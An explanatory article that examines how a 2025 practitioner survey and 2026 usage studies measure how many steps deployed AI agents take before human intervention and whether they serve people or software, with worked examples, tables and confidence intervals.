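# AI agents in production: how many steps they take before a person steps in, and whom they serve

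## What counts as a step, an intervention and a user

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools, such as a database query or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in several steps. Companies now use agents to diagnose faults in cloud infrastructure, write and test software, and help nurses check insurance authorisations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build agents, reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 92.5% serve people rather than other software. "Deployed" includes both agents in full production and those in pilots with real users.

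Both figures depend on definitions. Ten steps can take a few seconds or a whole afternoon, and the same system can count as serving a person or a piece of software, depending on how "user" is defined.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. A controlling program sends the model its instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a result for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to look up a policy number or run a test. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, which then chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or a question for the user, when someone stops it, or when it reaches a limit the developer set.

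Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study of coding agents, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, also defines agents by their use of tools. Pan and colleagues treat tools as optional and let respondents describe any system they themselves call an agent. Their data may therefore include systems that would not count as agents in the other two studies.

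A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool. A turn is everything the agent does from a user message until it stops, and it can contain no tool calls or hundreds. According to Anthropic, a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The word "step" is ambiguous. Pan and colleagues divide a task into subtasks and each subtask into small steps, such as model calls and tool use. By that definition, a model call and the tool call it triggers are two steps. But they asked builders how many "steps or cycles" an agent can execute before it needs user input, and a cycle most naturally means the model call and the resulting action together. A builder who counts cycles will report about half as many as one who counts every model call and tool call separately in the same system.

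### One run, several totals

One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an insurance agent with a fixed sequence of three subtasks: look up coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks. The agent has some freedom within each subtask, such as judging whether a case needs a person's attention, but the builders set the order and the expected output.

Suppose an agent of this kind receives a request to approve a knee operation. The details and counts are invented. For the coverage lookup, the model requests the policy record, then requests the list of exclusions and the patient's earlier approvals together, then writes that the policy covers the operation. This takes three model calls and three tool calls. For the medical review, it fetches the clinical notes and the insurer's criteria together, finds that the notes refer to a scan, fetches the scan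 report, and writes that the patient meets the criteria. This also takes three model calls and three tool calls. For the risk check, it searches the claims history once and adds a note that a nurse should confirm the date of a previous operation, which takes two model calls and one tool call. The nurse then reads the file and decides.

| What one counts | Total | Matching answer in the 2025 survey |
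|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | 3 | Four or fewer |
| Tool calls | 7 | Ten or fewer |
| Model calls, or cycles | 8 | Ten or fewer |
| Model calls and tool calls, each as a step | 15 | Tens |

So the same run can fall on either side of the ten-step threshold. When presenting their results, Pan and colleagues also describe the count as steps within a subtask. Counted that way, the longest stretch in the example is six steps. But the question respondents saw does not mention subtasks, so some of them may have counted the whole run.

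The wording also covers two different situations, which probably matters more than the arithmetic. Builders reported how many steps their agent *can* execute before it needs input. For some systems that is a configured maximum, and for others it is how many steps the job takes. The follow-up question on what determines the number offers both "preset limits" and "problem complexity" as answers. An agent that hands over its result after eight steps because the task was small may therefore get the same answer as an agent that its builders force to stop after eight, even though only the second case shows builders limiting autonomy.

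### How a person steps in

In their summary Pan and colleagues write of "human intervention", a phrase that can cover several quite different events.

The strictest form of intervention is required approval, where the agent stops before an action until someone approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on auto-approval to let it act without asking each time. Under the default, even a very capable model can take at most one action before it needs a person.

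An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Common reasons Anthropic found in Claude Code include choosing between approaches, clarifying a vague request, requesting missing login credentials and getting approval before an action. The last reason overlaps with required approval, but the product's settings determine in advance when approval is required, whereas these questions depend on the model's judgment of the situation. The model may ask too often or fail to ask when it should.

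In an interruption, the user stops an agent that would otherwise have continued, perhaps to supply a missing fact or because the agent is slow. In a takeover, the user also does the rest of the work. Pan and colleagues describe internal agents that answer employees' on-call requests while human engineers stand ready to take over. Usage logs do not always distinguish interruptions from takeovers. Anthropic counted some Claude Code users as interrupting when they had received enough help and wanted to continue alone, which is effectively a takeover.

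The last kind of intervention is review after the work is done. One agent in the interviews analyses faults in computer systems and proposes remedies, and engineers decide which to carry out. Such review doesn't limit how many steps come before it. A person might check every consequence of two hundred unattended steps, so a step count is a poor measure of oversight. Frequent pauses don't guarantee oversight either, since an agent could stop after every third step for a trivial confirmation and still send out a final result that nobody reads. Review is also the hardest kind of intervention for an outsider to detect, and Anthropic concedes that an agent that looks autonomous in its traffic may have a human reviewer later in the process.

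Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users rely more on auto-approval than newcomers do, and also interrupt more often. Combining the different kinds of intervention in a single total would make this difference in how people supervise look like a difference in how much they supervise.

### Who the user is, and what the user does

For the 92.5% figure, Pan and colleagues asked who or what the system's "primary direct users or consumers" are. Respondents chose one of four answers: other AI agents, other software, people inside the organisation, or people outside it. The user here is whoever or whatever uses the output, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as the human or AI that issues the initial request.

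The two definitions usually identify the same user. They differ when a monitoring program detects a fault and starts an agent, and an engineer reads the agent's report. The program made the request, but the engineer is the consumer. It can also be hard to tell where one system ends and the next begins. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. Someone who built only the medical agent might answer "other AI agents" in the survey, while someone who built the whole product would say it serves people.

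The definition of "user" also affects the step figure. The question about steps refers to "user input" and explicitly counts non-humans as users, so "human intervention" is slightly narrower than what respondents were asked about. The difference cannot be large, because more than nine in ten of the systems serve people.

The survey also had a question about what the system requires of its user, with four roles to choose from. An *operator* starts tasks, gives guidance and decides when a task is finished. An *approver* accepts the agent's solution, without necessarily guiding it. An *observer* passively monitors whether the system is working as expected. An *optimizer* steps in to correct the agent or improve its performance, without necessarily being an operator or approver. Respondents could select several roles and rank them.

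Feng and colleagues use some of the same words for a different purpose, a five-level scale of autonomy. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to assess risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

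| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Nearest role in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Operator |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work; the user can take over | Operator and optimizer |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and consults the user on expertise and preferences | No close match |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a go-ahead in specified risky situations | Approver, in part |
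| 5 | Observer | The agent has full autonomy; the user can only monitor | Observer |

Feng and colleagues illustrate that the level is a design choice by holding the model, the tools and the request constant. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At level 3, the agent carries out the plan and asks the user which literature to examine more closely. The user can comment or pause the work but may be unable to take control. A highly capable agent can therefore operate at a low level if its builders make it consult the user before each action.

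The survey and the five-level scale share some terms but use them differently, and "approver" is the most misleading. In the survey, an approver accepts a solution at the end, while at level 4 of the scale, the approver gives permission for particular risky actions along the way. The nurse in the insurance example is an approver in the survey's sense, but the agent is hard to place on the scale because it goes through its whole sequence without consulting anyone and then cannot put its conclusion into effect. The survey also uses "operator" more loosely, since a user who sets a task, gives some guidance and declares it finished could be working with an agent at any of the first three levels. The labels in a rival 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describe the AI's role rather than the user's, so "consultant" there means an AI that takes on a substantive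 role only when a person calls on it.

Autonomy in this sense is also separate from power. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. This agent is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing besides arithmetic. A long unattended run may come from an agent with similarly little power.

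### Steps, machine time and human working time

People measure the length of an agent's work in steps, in elapsed time, or in the time a person would need for the same task. The insurance run above might take an agent eight cycles and two minutes, and a nurse forty minutes (these numbers are also invented).

Steps, elapsed time and amount of work can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A single step may start a software test that runs for an hour. A more capable model may do the same work faster, and helper agents running in parallel shorten the elapsed time without reducing the amount of work. For these reasons, Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Elapsed time is also an imperfect way to compare agents with people. Builders told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task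 to a colleague. That implies the colleague would take over fifty minutes, but may spend some of that time on other things.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It belongs to the third unit, and it doesn't determine how long the model runs or how many steps it takes. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and may take six steps or sixty to do it. If its users insist on approving every action, its longest unattended run falls to one step, but its time horizon doesn't change.

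## The 2025 practitioner survey: steps before user input

The 68% figure comes from 60 answers. Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses, but most respondents skipped the question about steps or stopped before they reached it, and the researchers then excluded systems not yet in use. Sixty answers are too few to estimate the share precisely, though that is a respectable number for a subject on which companies publish very little. The wording of the question also leaves real doubt about what the builders were reporting.

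### How the survey reached builders

Pan and colleagues began interviewing teams in April 2025 and wrote the survey partly to confirm patterns they had noticed in the interviews. They tested the questions on agent developers outside the study, revised them, and collected responses from July 28 to October 29, 2025. The form had 47 questions, about half of them single-choice, and earlier answers determined which later questions a respondent saw. Respondents could skip anything except a few gateway items, such as a consent statement and a question on how many agent systems they worked on.

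Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at the Agentic AI Summit, which a UC Berkeley research centre held on August 2, and at a San Francisco meetup on agents in production three days later. They also recruited through a free online Berkeley course on agents and through LinkedIn, Discord and X. Surveys like this have to rely on volunteers because nobody has a register of deployed agents from which to draw a random sample. Most of the volunteers were software and machine-learning engineers, which is a strength because an engineer who built a system is more likely to know how many steps it can take than the executives who answer most surveys about AI adoption.

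The way participants were recruited shaped the sample. Several of the researchers work at IBM or at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and they recruited some participants through professional networks. Of the 69 deployed systems whose builders named a field, 48% were in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services (a system could belong to several). It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the step count. Banks have good reasons to require a person's approval, which would make runs shorter, while people who attend an agent summit may build more adventurous systems than the average company does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the skew towards their own networks and describe the study as a record of the leading edge of practice, not of agent development as a whole.

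Respondents who worked on several systems had to choose one and answer every question about it. They could pick the one they knew best or the most developed one, which the instructions defined as the closest to production with the most users. They could also fill in the form again for other systems. Each response therefore describes one system, but one person may have submitted several responses, and two colleagues may have described the same system.

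### From 306 responses to 60 answers

| Group | Number | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 306 | |
| Had contributed to at least one agent system | 294 | 96% |
| Gave the system's stage of deployment | 111 | 38% |
| System in production or pilot | 86 | 77% |
| Answered the question about steps | 60 | 70% |

The survey lost the most respondents at the question about deployment. Before that question, the form asked for contact details (which respondents could postpone), links to code or publications, and keywords for the system's field. Some people may have given up at those requests, or decided that their employer would not want them to continue.

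Respondents chose among seven answers for the stage of deployment. "Active production" meant that the intended users were using the system in live operation, and "pilot" meant a release to a controlled group of users or environments. The other answers covered systems still in development, prototypes, retired systems, research or teaching projects never meant for production, and "unknown". Pilots are often supervised more closely than the finished product will be, so counting them as deployed may lower the step counts somewhat.

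In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Pan and colleagues still write that 82% of the 111 systems were in production or pilot use. That would be 91 systems, five more than the 86 they analyse. Since 86 is 82% of 105, the figures would agree if the percentage left out six respondents, perhaps those who answered "unknown", but that is a guess. The discrepancy is too small to matter much for the step figure.

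It is more doubtful that the 82% shows agents moving rapidly from prototype to real use, as Pan and colleagues infer. They asked people with several systems to report on the most developed one, so one would expect a high share of deployed systems whatever the pace of deployment in the industry.

The sample also shrinks by different amounts for different results, which is easy to miss in the abstract. One sentence there reports that 68% of agents take at most ten steps, 70% rely on prompting ready-made models, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The first figure comes from 60 survey answers, and the second is 14 of the 20 teams interviewed. The third comes from 31 survey answers, because the evaluation question was in an additional part of the form that many people did not fill in.

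### What builders answered

Pan and colleagues asked "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required". Respondents chose one answer: four or fewer, ten or fewer, tens, hundreds, thousands, millions, more, or no limit. The scale is coarse, so a builder whose agent can take twelve steps has to choose between "ten or fewer" and "tens".

Pan and colleagues report that 47% of the deployed agents take four steps or fewer before user input, and 68% take ten or fewer. There were 60 answers, so these percentages correspond to 28 and 41 systems.

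| Answer | Systems (of 60) | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 28 | 47% | 35–59% |
| Five to ten | 13 | 22% | 13–34% |
| Tens or more, including no limit | 19 | 32% | 21–44% |
| Ten or fewer (first two rows together) | 41 | 68% | 56–79% |

Pan and colleagues write in the abstract that 68% of agents execute "at most 10 steps", which matches the answer on the form, but in the body they write "fewer than 10", which would exclude an agent that takes exactly ten. "At most ten" is correct. The difference could matter because a developer might well choose a round number like ten as a limit, so some of the 13 systems in the middle row could take exactly ten steps. The similar change from "four or fewer" to "fewer than 5" makes no difference because steps are whole numbers.

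The paper's introduction also cites the 68% as a sign that teams use static workflows, meaning sequences of subtasks that the builders set in advance. But the number of steps is weak evidence of who decided their order. Some of the fixed pipelines described in the paper's interviews have more than twenty subtasks, and an agent with complete freedom to plan may need only three steps for a simple question.

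### How much could the 68% move?

Suppose first that the 60 systems were a random draw from all deployed agents. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample, is then

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (41/60), n is the number of answers (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The centre comes out at 67.2% and the margin at 11.5 percentage points, so the range runs from roughly 56% to 79%. Pan and colleagues use another method for their categorical comparisons, in which they redraw the answers at random 1,000 times and see how much the result varies. This captures the same kind of uncertainty. In the abstract, however, the 68% stands alone.

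The systems were not a random sample, and the interval does not account for that. A cruder calculation addresses one part of the problem, the 26 of 86 deployed systems with no answer on steps. The share at ten or fewer steps would be 41 of 86 (48%) if all 26 could run past ten, and 67 of 86 (78%) if none could. Both extremes are unlikely, but there is some reason to suspect that the missing answers lean towards longer or more variable runs. The question had no "I don't know" option, so someone whose agent takes six steps one day and sixty the next had to estimate or skip it, while someone who built a fixed four-step sequence could answer at once.

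How people count steps could matter just as much. In the insurance example, the same run contained eight cycles or fifteen separate model and tool calls. If the builders of the 13 systems in the five-to-ten band were counting cycles, counting calls instead would roughly double their numbers and put most of them above ten, so the share at ten or fewer would fall towards 47%. The share could also rise if everyone counted cycles, since a builder who answered "tens" after counting every call might have an agent with only eight cycles. The 28 systems at four or fewer are less sensitive to the counting method, because even twice four is under ten. It is therefore safer to say that about half of the deployed agents in the sample can take only a handful of steps than to rely on the exact threshold of ten.

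The 68% is also a share of systems, so a pilot with 200 users counts as much as a product with a million. Only 35 respondents gave a number of daily users. Fifteen reported hundreds, and nine reported anything from tens of thousands to more than a million. If a few widely used coding agents do a large part of all agent work, they would barely show up in the survey, and a typical agent run could look quite different from a run of a typical system.

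### Limits and finished tasks

Pan and colleagues interpret the short runs as evidence that teams deliberately constrain autonomy, and they cite the 68% in the paper to support this. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they write that teams "limit how many steps an agent can take alone". The survey question can't establish this by itself, because agents could also take few steps when their tasks are small.

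Two builders could also give opposite answers about the same simple agent. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and files the document, three steps in all, without ever asking for user input. One builder might answer "four or fewer" because the agent never takes more than three steps. Another might read the question literally and answer "no limit" because the agent never requires user input. Both answers would be accurate. Some of the 41 short answers may therefore come from agents with no imposed limit, and some of the 19 long answers may come from agents that take very few steps.

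The word "can" in the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. A builder whose agent can take up to fifty steps but usually finishes in six should answer "tens". To the extent that respondents understood the question this way, the survey measures the maximum number of steps, and typical runs are shorter than the figures suggest. This matters when comparing the survey with usage logs, which record what agents actually did.

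The five deployed systems that mainly serve software affect the result less. If respondents answered the steps question for all five, excluding them would put the share of systems that take ten or fewer steps before user input between 65% and 75%, depending on the answers.

In a follow-up question, Pan and colleagues asked what determines the number of steps. The options included problem complexity, preset limits, unpredictability in the agent's planning, and "I do not know, or I have not measured". The paper contains no breakdown of the answers, which is a pity because this question bears more directly on the headline than any other in the survey. If most builders of short-running agents chose preset limits, the case that they deliberately restrain their agents would be strong, but if most chose problem complexity, the 68% would mainly describe the size of the jobs that companies give to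 agents.

Pan and colleagues give no breakdown. Citing their interviews, they write that problem complexity, unpredictable planning and latency (the time the agent takes to respond) lead teams to set limits deliberately. Some interviewed teams do impose hard caps on steps or model calls, but this doesn't show how many of the 41 systems those limits account for.

Of the 53 deployed systems in the survey whose builders answered a question on response time, 66% were allowed to take minutes or longer, or had no limit yet. Ten steps often take less time than that. So for many of these systems, users' impatience is probably not why runs are short, although it clearly matters for some, such as voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation.

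### Do teams tighten autonomy on release?

Pan and colleagues also compare the 60 deployed agents with all 89 systems with an answer to the question about steps, including prototypes and research projects. The larger group has longer runs, with more systems in the "tens" and "no limit" categories. They explain that developers explore high autonomy early on, then deliberately limit it in production to control costs, delays and errors that lead to further errors.

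The comparison is between all 89 systems and the 60 of them that are deployed, so the deployed systems are in both groups. It would be better to compare those 60 with the other 29. The overlap helps Pan and colleagues in one respect, because it hides about two-thirds of any difference between deployed systems and the rest. If 60% of all 89 systems took ten steps or fewer (an invented figure), the share among the 29 would be only about 43%, and an 8-point gap in the charts would mean a 25-point gap between the 60 and the 29.

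But with only 29 systems in one group, a conventional statistical test could distinguish the two groups only if their shares at ten steps or fewer differed by at least about 22 percentage points. Since 41 of the 60 systems in the other group were at ten steps or fewer, 13 or fewer of the 29 would have to be. A smaller difference could easily be chance.

It is also unclear what systems the 29 answers describe, so calling those systems prototypes is a stretch. Of the 111 respondents who gave a stage of deployment, 86 had deployed systems, which leaves at most 25 with systems at any other stage. At least four of the 29 answers must therefore come from people who gave no stage, and some of their systems may well be in production. The rest can include retired systems that were once deployed, as well as teaching projects never meant for deployment.

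Even a large and reliable difference would not show whether builders had tightened the limits on a system's autonomy over time, because the survey observed each system only once. The same pattern would appear if teams never changed their limits and long-running prototypes failed to reach production, perhaps because they were unreliable or too expensive. It would also appear if people build research agents for bigger tasks than the ones companies buy agents for. Selection of this kind would still show that short-running agents are the ones that reach production.

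All three explanations are plausible, and they probably operate together. The survey cannot separate them because its form had no question about whether the builders of deployed agents had lowered the step limit before release, or by how much.

### The 2026 version

The study appeared at ICML in 2026, but its figures come from a survey that closed in October 2025. The conference paper reports the same 68% but describes the sample differently. The conference's website also lists the study under another title, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, with an abstract that gives the number of practitioners surveyed as 306. In the conference paper's abstract, Pan and colleagues instead write of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. This is an improvement, since a reader of the other abstract would naturally take the 68% to mean about 208 of the 306. Still, only 60 practitioners answered the question,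 26 fewer than the new abstract's 86.

The paper's limitations section is much more cautious than its abstract. Pan and colleagues note that the field is moving fast and that fine-grained patterns may shift, and they ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners approach deployment "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". The models that the interviewed teams named as the best available, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all have successors now. A limit of eight steps may now be higher if the builder set it because the model of the day tended to go wrong after that, but a better model would not change the number if the job only ever took eight steps. Without a breakdown of reasons, it is also hard to say how quickly the 68% figure goes out of date.

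Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems. An audit could compare the step limit in an agent's settings with the number of steps the agent actually takes before it stops, which can't be told apart in a builder's single survey answer.

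## People or software: whom deployed agents serve

In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, builders named the primary user of 67 deployed systems, and for 62 of them (92.5%) that user was a person. This result is more reliable than the 68% figure for steps, because the majority is so large that neither the small sample nor the skipped answers could plausibly reverse it. But the 92.5% is a share of systems, and the share of agent runs that serve people could be quite different.

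### Sixty-two of 67 systems

| Primary user | Systems (of 67) | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the organisation | 35 | 52.2% | 40–64% |
| People outside it | 27 | 40.3% | 29–52% |
| Other software or AI agents | 5 | 7.5% | 3–16% |
| People, inside or outside | 62 | 92.5% | 84–97% |

The counts follow from the percentages that Pan and colleagues publish. The ranges are Wilson intervals, as for the step figure.

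The question went unanswered for another 19 deployed systems. Even if all 19 served software, the share serving people would still be 72% (62 of 86). If all 19 served people, it would be 94%.

The form's wording may have raised the share of systems reported as serving people, though. Respondents were asked how many systems they would personally describe as "AI agents", "agentic" or "assistants", and an assistant almost always assists a person. An engineer who runs a language model inside a data pipeline, where its output goes to another program, may not use any of those terms for it and may never have started the form. The answers can't be used to estimate how many such systems the survey missed.

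Pan and colleagues report much the same pattern across all 103 systems for which they had an answer, including prototypes and research projects, and conclude that serving people is the default even in early experiments. But as with the step counts, the 103 include the deployed systems, which can hide a difference in the other 36. If six of those 36 served software (an invented figure), that would be 17%, more than twice the 7.5% among deployed systems, but the share for all 103 would still be only 11%.

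### Employees and customers

Thirty-five systems serve employees and 27 serve outsiders. That gap is too small to establish that most agents serving people are internal. If the two kinds were equally common, a random sample of 62 would show a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, however, 15 serve users at outside enterprises and only five serve their own colleagues. The interviews and the survey probably differ because the researchers recruited participants differently. They began the interviews with teams at large technology companies in their own network, and such companies often build software to sell. The survey was open to any engineer who had built an agent, including those who built one for their own colleagues.

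The form also defines outsiders as people outside the organisation that built the agent. Nurses who use an agent to check insurance authorisations are therefore insiders if their hospital group built it, but outside customers if the group bought it from a software company. So the 40.3% is not the share of agents that serve consumers. Judging by the interviews, many of the outsiders are professionals at work, since Pan and colleagues found that both internal and external systems commonly support specialists who can interpret the output.

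Pan and colleagues suggest that most agents serve employees partly because teams are cautious. Teams said they release agents to colleagues first because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone who can correct them is close by. If that is the main reason, the internal share should shrink as those agents move on to customers, and it should be higher among pilots than among finished products. But some internal agents will never leave the company, because their job exists only there.

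### Systems, users and runs

Builders of 35 systems gave Pan and colleagues a number of daily users. Fifteen of these systems (42.9%) have hundreds of daily users each, or fewer than 15,000 in total. The nine largest (25.7%) have at least 90,000 in total, and possibly many millions.

Few companies have tens of thousands of employees who would use the same agent every day, so the largest systems probably serve outsiders. If so, employees would be a small minority of all users, even though most systems are built for employees. Pan and colleagues report system size and user type separately, so this is a guess.

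Counting runs rather than systems could also change the human share. A person makes a handful of requests a day, but a program can call an agent every time a customer pays a bill. Suppose that each of the 62 systems serving people completes 1,000 runs a day. The table uses invented run counts to show how the human share of runs changes as the other five systems complete more runs.

| Runs a day, each system serving people | Runs a day, each system serving software | Runs that serve people |
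|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 12,400 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 20% |
| 1,000, except one consumer product with 1 million | 50,000 | 81% |

In the third row, the five systems that serve software produce 250,000 of the 312,000 daily runs, yet a survey of builders would still show that 92.5% of agents serve people. The last row shows how a single popular product could raise the share of runs that serve people again. The form asked how many end-user tasks each system processes a day, but the paper contains no results from that question. Even rough answers for the five systems would show which row is closest to the truth.

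Gaps of this size occur in real usage data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of OpenAI's agent Codex with use of ChatGPT, measured in output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. Among engineers with accounts through their employer, the average user produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers generated across the two products. The figures differ because many of the engineers did not use Codex at all and those who did generated far more text. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

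Respondents could also give only one answer about each system's users. An agent that diagnoses faults might write a report for an engineer and also send a structured version to the program that opens repair tickets, but its builder would probably name only the engineer. Builders with several systems described just one, which may also have raised the share of systems reported as serving people, because builders are more likely to pick a product that people use directly than a component that only other programs call.

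Agents inside a larger product, like the medical agent behind a chatbot, can go uncounted. If each of the 62 systems serving people contained two helper agents that report only to a main agent, counting every agent separately would lower the share that serve a person directly to 62 of 191 (32%), with no change in the products or their users.

### What consumers ask an agent to do

A consumer agent with millions of users would count as a single answer in the survey. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do with a consumer agent, the one built into Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The agent can take over the browser to fill a shopping basket or book a flight, and can act in connected applications such as email and calendars.

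The researchers, some of whom work at Perplexity, randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent between July 9 and October 22, 2025, and used an automated classifier to sort all of these users' requests to the agent. They counted only requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, which excluded plain web searches. Personal matters made up 55% of requests, professional work 30% and education 16% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

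Shopping for goods was the most common kind of personal request, and editing documents was the most common professional one. Help with course exercises was the largest single task, at 9% of all requests. These uses differ greatly from the insurance reviews and fault reports that dominate accounts of agents in companies, and a survey of builders would reveal very little about them.

The classifier behind these percentages matched the reference labels for personal, professional or educational use on only 83% of 1,000 test requests, although some of its errors will cancel out in the totals. Yang and colleagues left out everyone with an enterprise account, so professional use of Comet as a whole was probably above 30%. They caution that Perplexity promoted Comet on campuses around the start of the autumn term, which may have temporarily raised the educational share.

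Enthusiasts are also overrepresented in the data. On the first day, Comet was open only to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list. These first-day users were 4.3% of all users but made 18.9% of the requests to the agent. Perplexity opened the browser to everyone on October 2, only 20 days before the data end. A later sample with more ordinary users might contain a different mix of requests.

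The Comet study covers only requests that people typed into a browser, so it can't show how much agent work serves people. It does show that an agent can serve a person without that person supervising it. Pan and colleagues write that having mostly human users, as the agents in their survey do, enables "direct human oversight". That is true in the sense that somebody receives the output. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, gives Comet its highest autonomy rating because the agent "proceeds autonomously once initiated". A Comet user may therefore start a run and get the result without approving anything in between, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations.

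### Runs that software starts

The survey asked only who uses an agent's output, not who or what started the run.

| Who starts the run | Who uses the result | Example | Likely answer in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | A sales employee asks for a summary of a customer's history | People |
| Software | A person | A scheduled program has an agent review the night's insurance claims, and nurses read the results in the morning | People |
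| Software | Software | A program sends each new record to an agent and stores the category that comes back | Software |
| An agent | An agent | A coding agent sends a helper to search the files | None, if the builder describes the whole product |

The case in the second row may be common. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have agents that can work while nobody is waiting for them, and some collect requests and process them hourly or overnight. Five of the 15 run their agents as background processes. In such cases, a timer may start the run even though a person made the original request or needs the result, so the 92.5% figure doesn't rule out a large amount of work that no person starts directly.

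The company that runs a model can see every request, so it should be able to measure that amount from its usage logs. But the two big 2026 studies of coding agents mostly concern people at a keyboard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, all of them interactive, meaning that a person and the agent exchange messages. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out is "a substantial share of activity" and calls a way of measuring it a priority for future work, but gives no number. "Substantial" could mean 15% or 60%, and the share would also depend on whether one counted sessions, actions or generated text.

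Even an exact figure for non-interactive use would not measure the share of runs that software starts. A developer can start a non-interactive run by typing one command that sends an agent through 500 files, and then leave. An agent can also start a helper agent while a person is typing in the same session.

Anthropic sorted interactive Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Two categories, testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines, together made up 5% of sessions, so orchestration alone accounted for at most 5%. That figure leaves out sessions that used other agents for another purpose. A session to build a website, for example, would count as building even if the main agent used a dozen helpers.

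OpenAI's data have a similar gap. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script, when they measure how long Codex runs each day. They do report how many agents people run at the same time, counting turns in separate conversation threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds. In the week before June 11, 2026, 67.4% of users with organisational accounts and 63.9% of users with personal accounts never had two agents running at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point.

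OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and know the product unusually well, so their habits are at best a hint of what other companies might do later. Johnston and colleagues interpret the overlapping agents as a team that one person delegates to and reviews, but they do not report how many of those agents were started by another agent. The figures therefore indicate how many agents may be competing for one person's attention, but provide very little information about how agents interact with each other.

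None of these studies gives a representative figure for scheduled runs, helper agents or requests that one agent sends to another. The 7.5% from the 2025 survey is not a substitute, because it concerns who uses the output and is based on five systems. Estimates of how much API traffic involves a person are not substitutes either, because a person may well supervise a run that a program started. A figure from Anthropic or OpenAI would be much better, but it would describe only one company's customers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that research on agent use has relied on US-based platforms and that there is little evidence from Chinese ones.

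The companies that run the models could produce part of the missing figure by logging whether a person, a timer or another agent started each run. It is harder to tell who uses the result, because the log usually ends when the output leaves the system. It then doesn't show whether a person read the output, another program processed it, or nobody opened it.

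## Twenty deployed systems and why their builders keep runs short

The survey gave builders little room to explain why their agents take few steps. The other half of the study, in which Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents, provides better evidence of the reasons. The interviews leave little doubt that many builders restrict their agents on purpose. But most of the restrictions limit what an agent may do, and only a hard cap directly limits how many steps it takes.

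### How the interviews worked

Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full production and six were in the final phase of a pilot. The interviews ran from April to November 2025 and lasted 30 to 90 minutes each. In each one, two to five researchers unaffiliated with the organisation spoke to engineers and technical leads who had worked on the system. At least three researchers then independently labelled the themes in each set of notes and settled their disagreements in discussion.

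Fifteen of the teams came from late-stage or mature organisations and five from startups. All had agents that had reached users, which limits what we can learn from them. In 16 of the 20 systems, the builders had fixed the order of the work in advance. Perhaps a fixed order helps an agent succeed, or perhaps nearly everyone builds agents this way, including teams whose projects failed. It is hard to tell without a comparison group of abandoned systems.

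The interview outline includes a question about the ratio of automation to human interaction and whether that ratio is "by design or limitation", and interviewers had instructions to prioritize this topic. But Pan and colleagues present the answers as themes with examples and don't count how many teams gave each reason for limiting steps.

### Four of the systems

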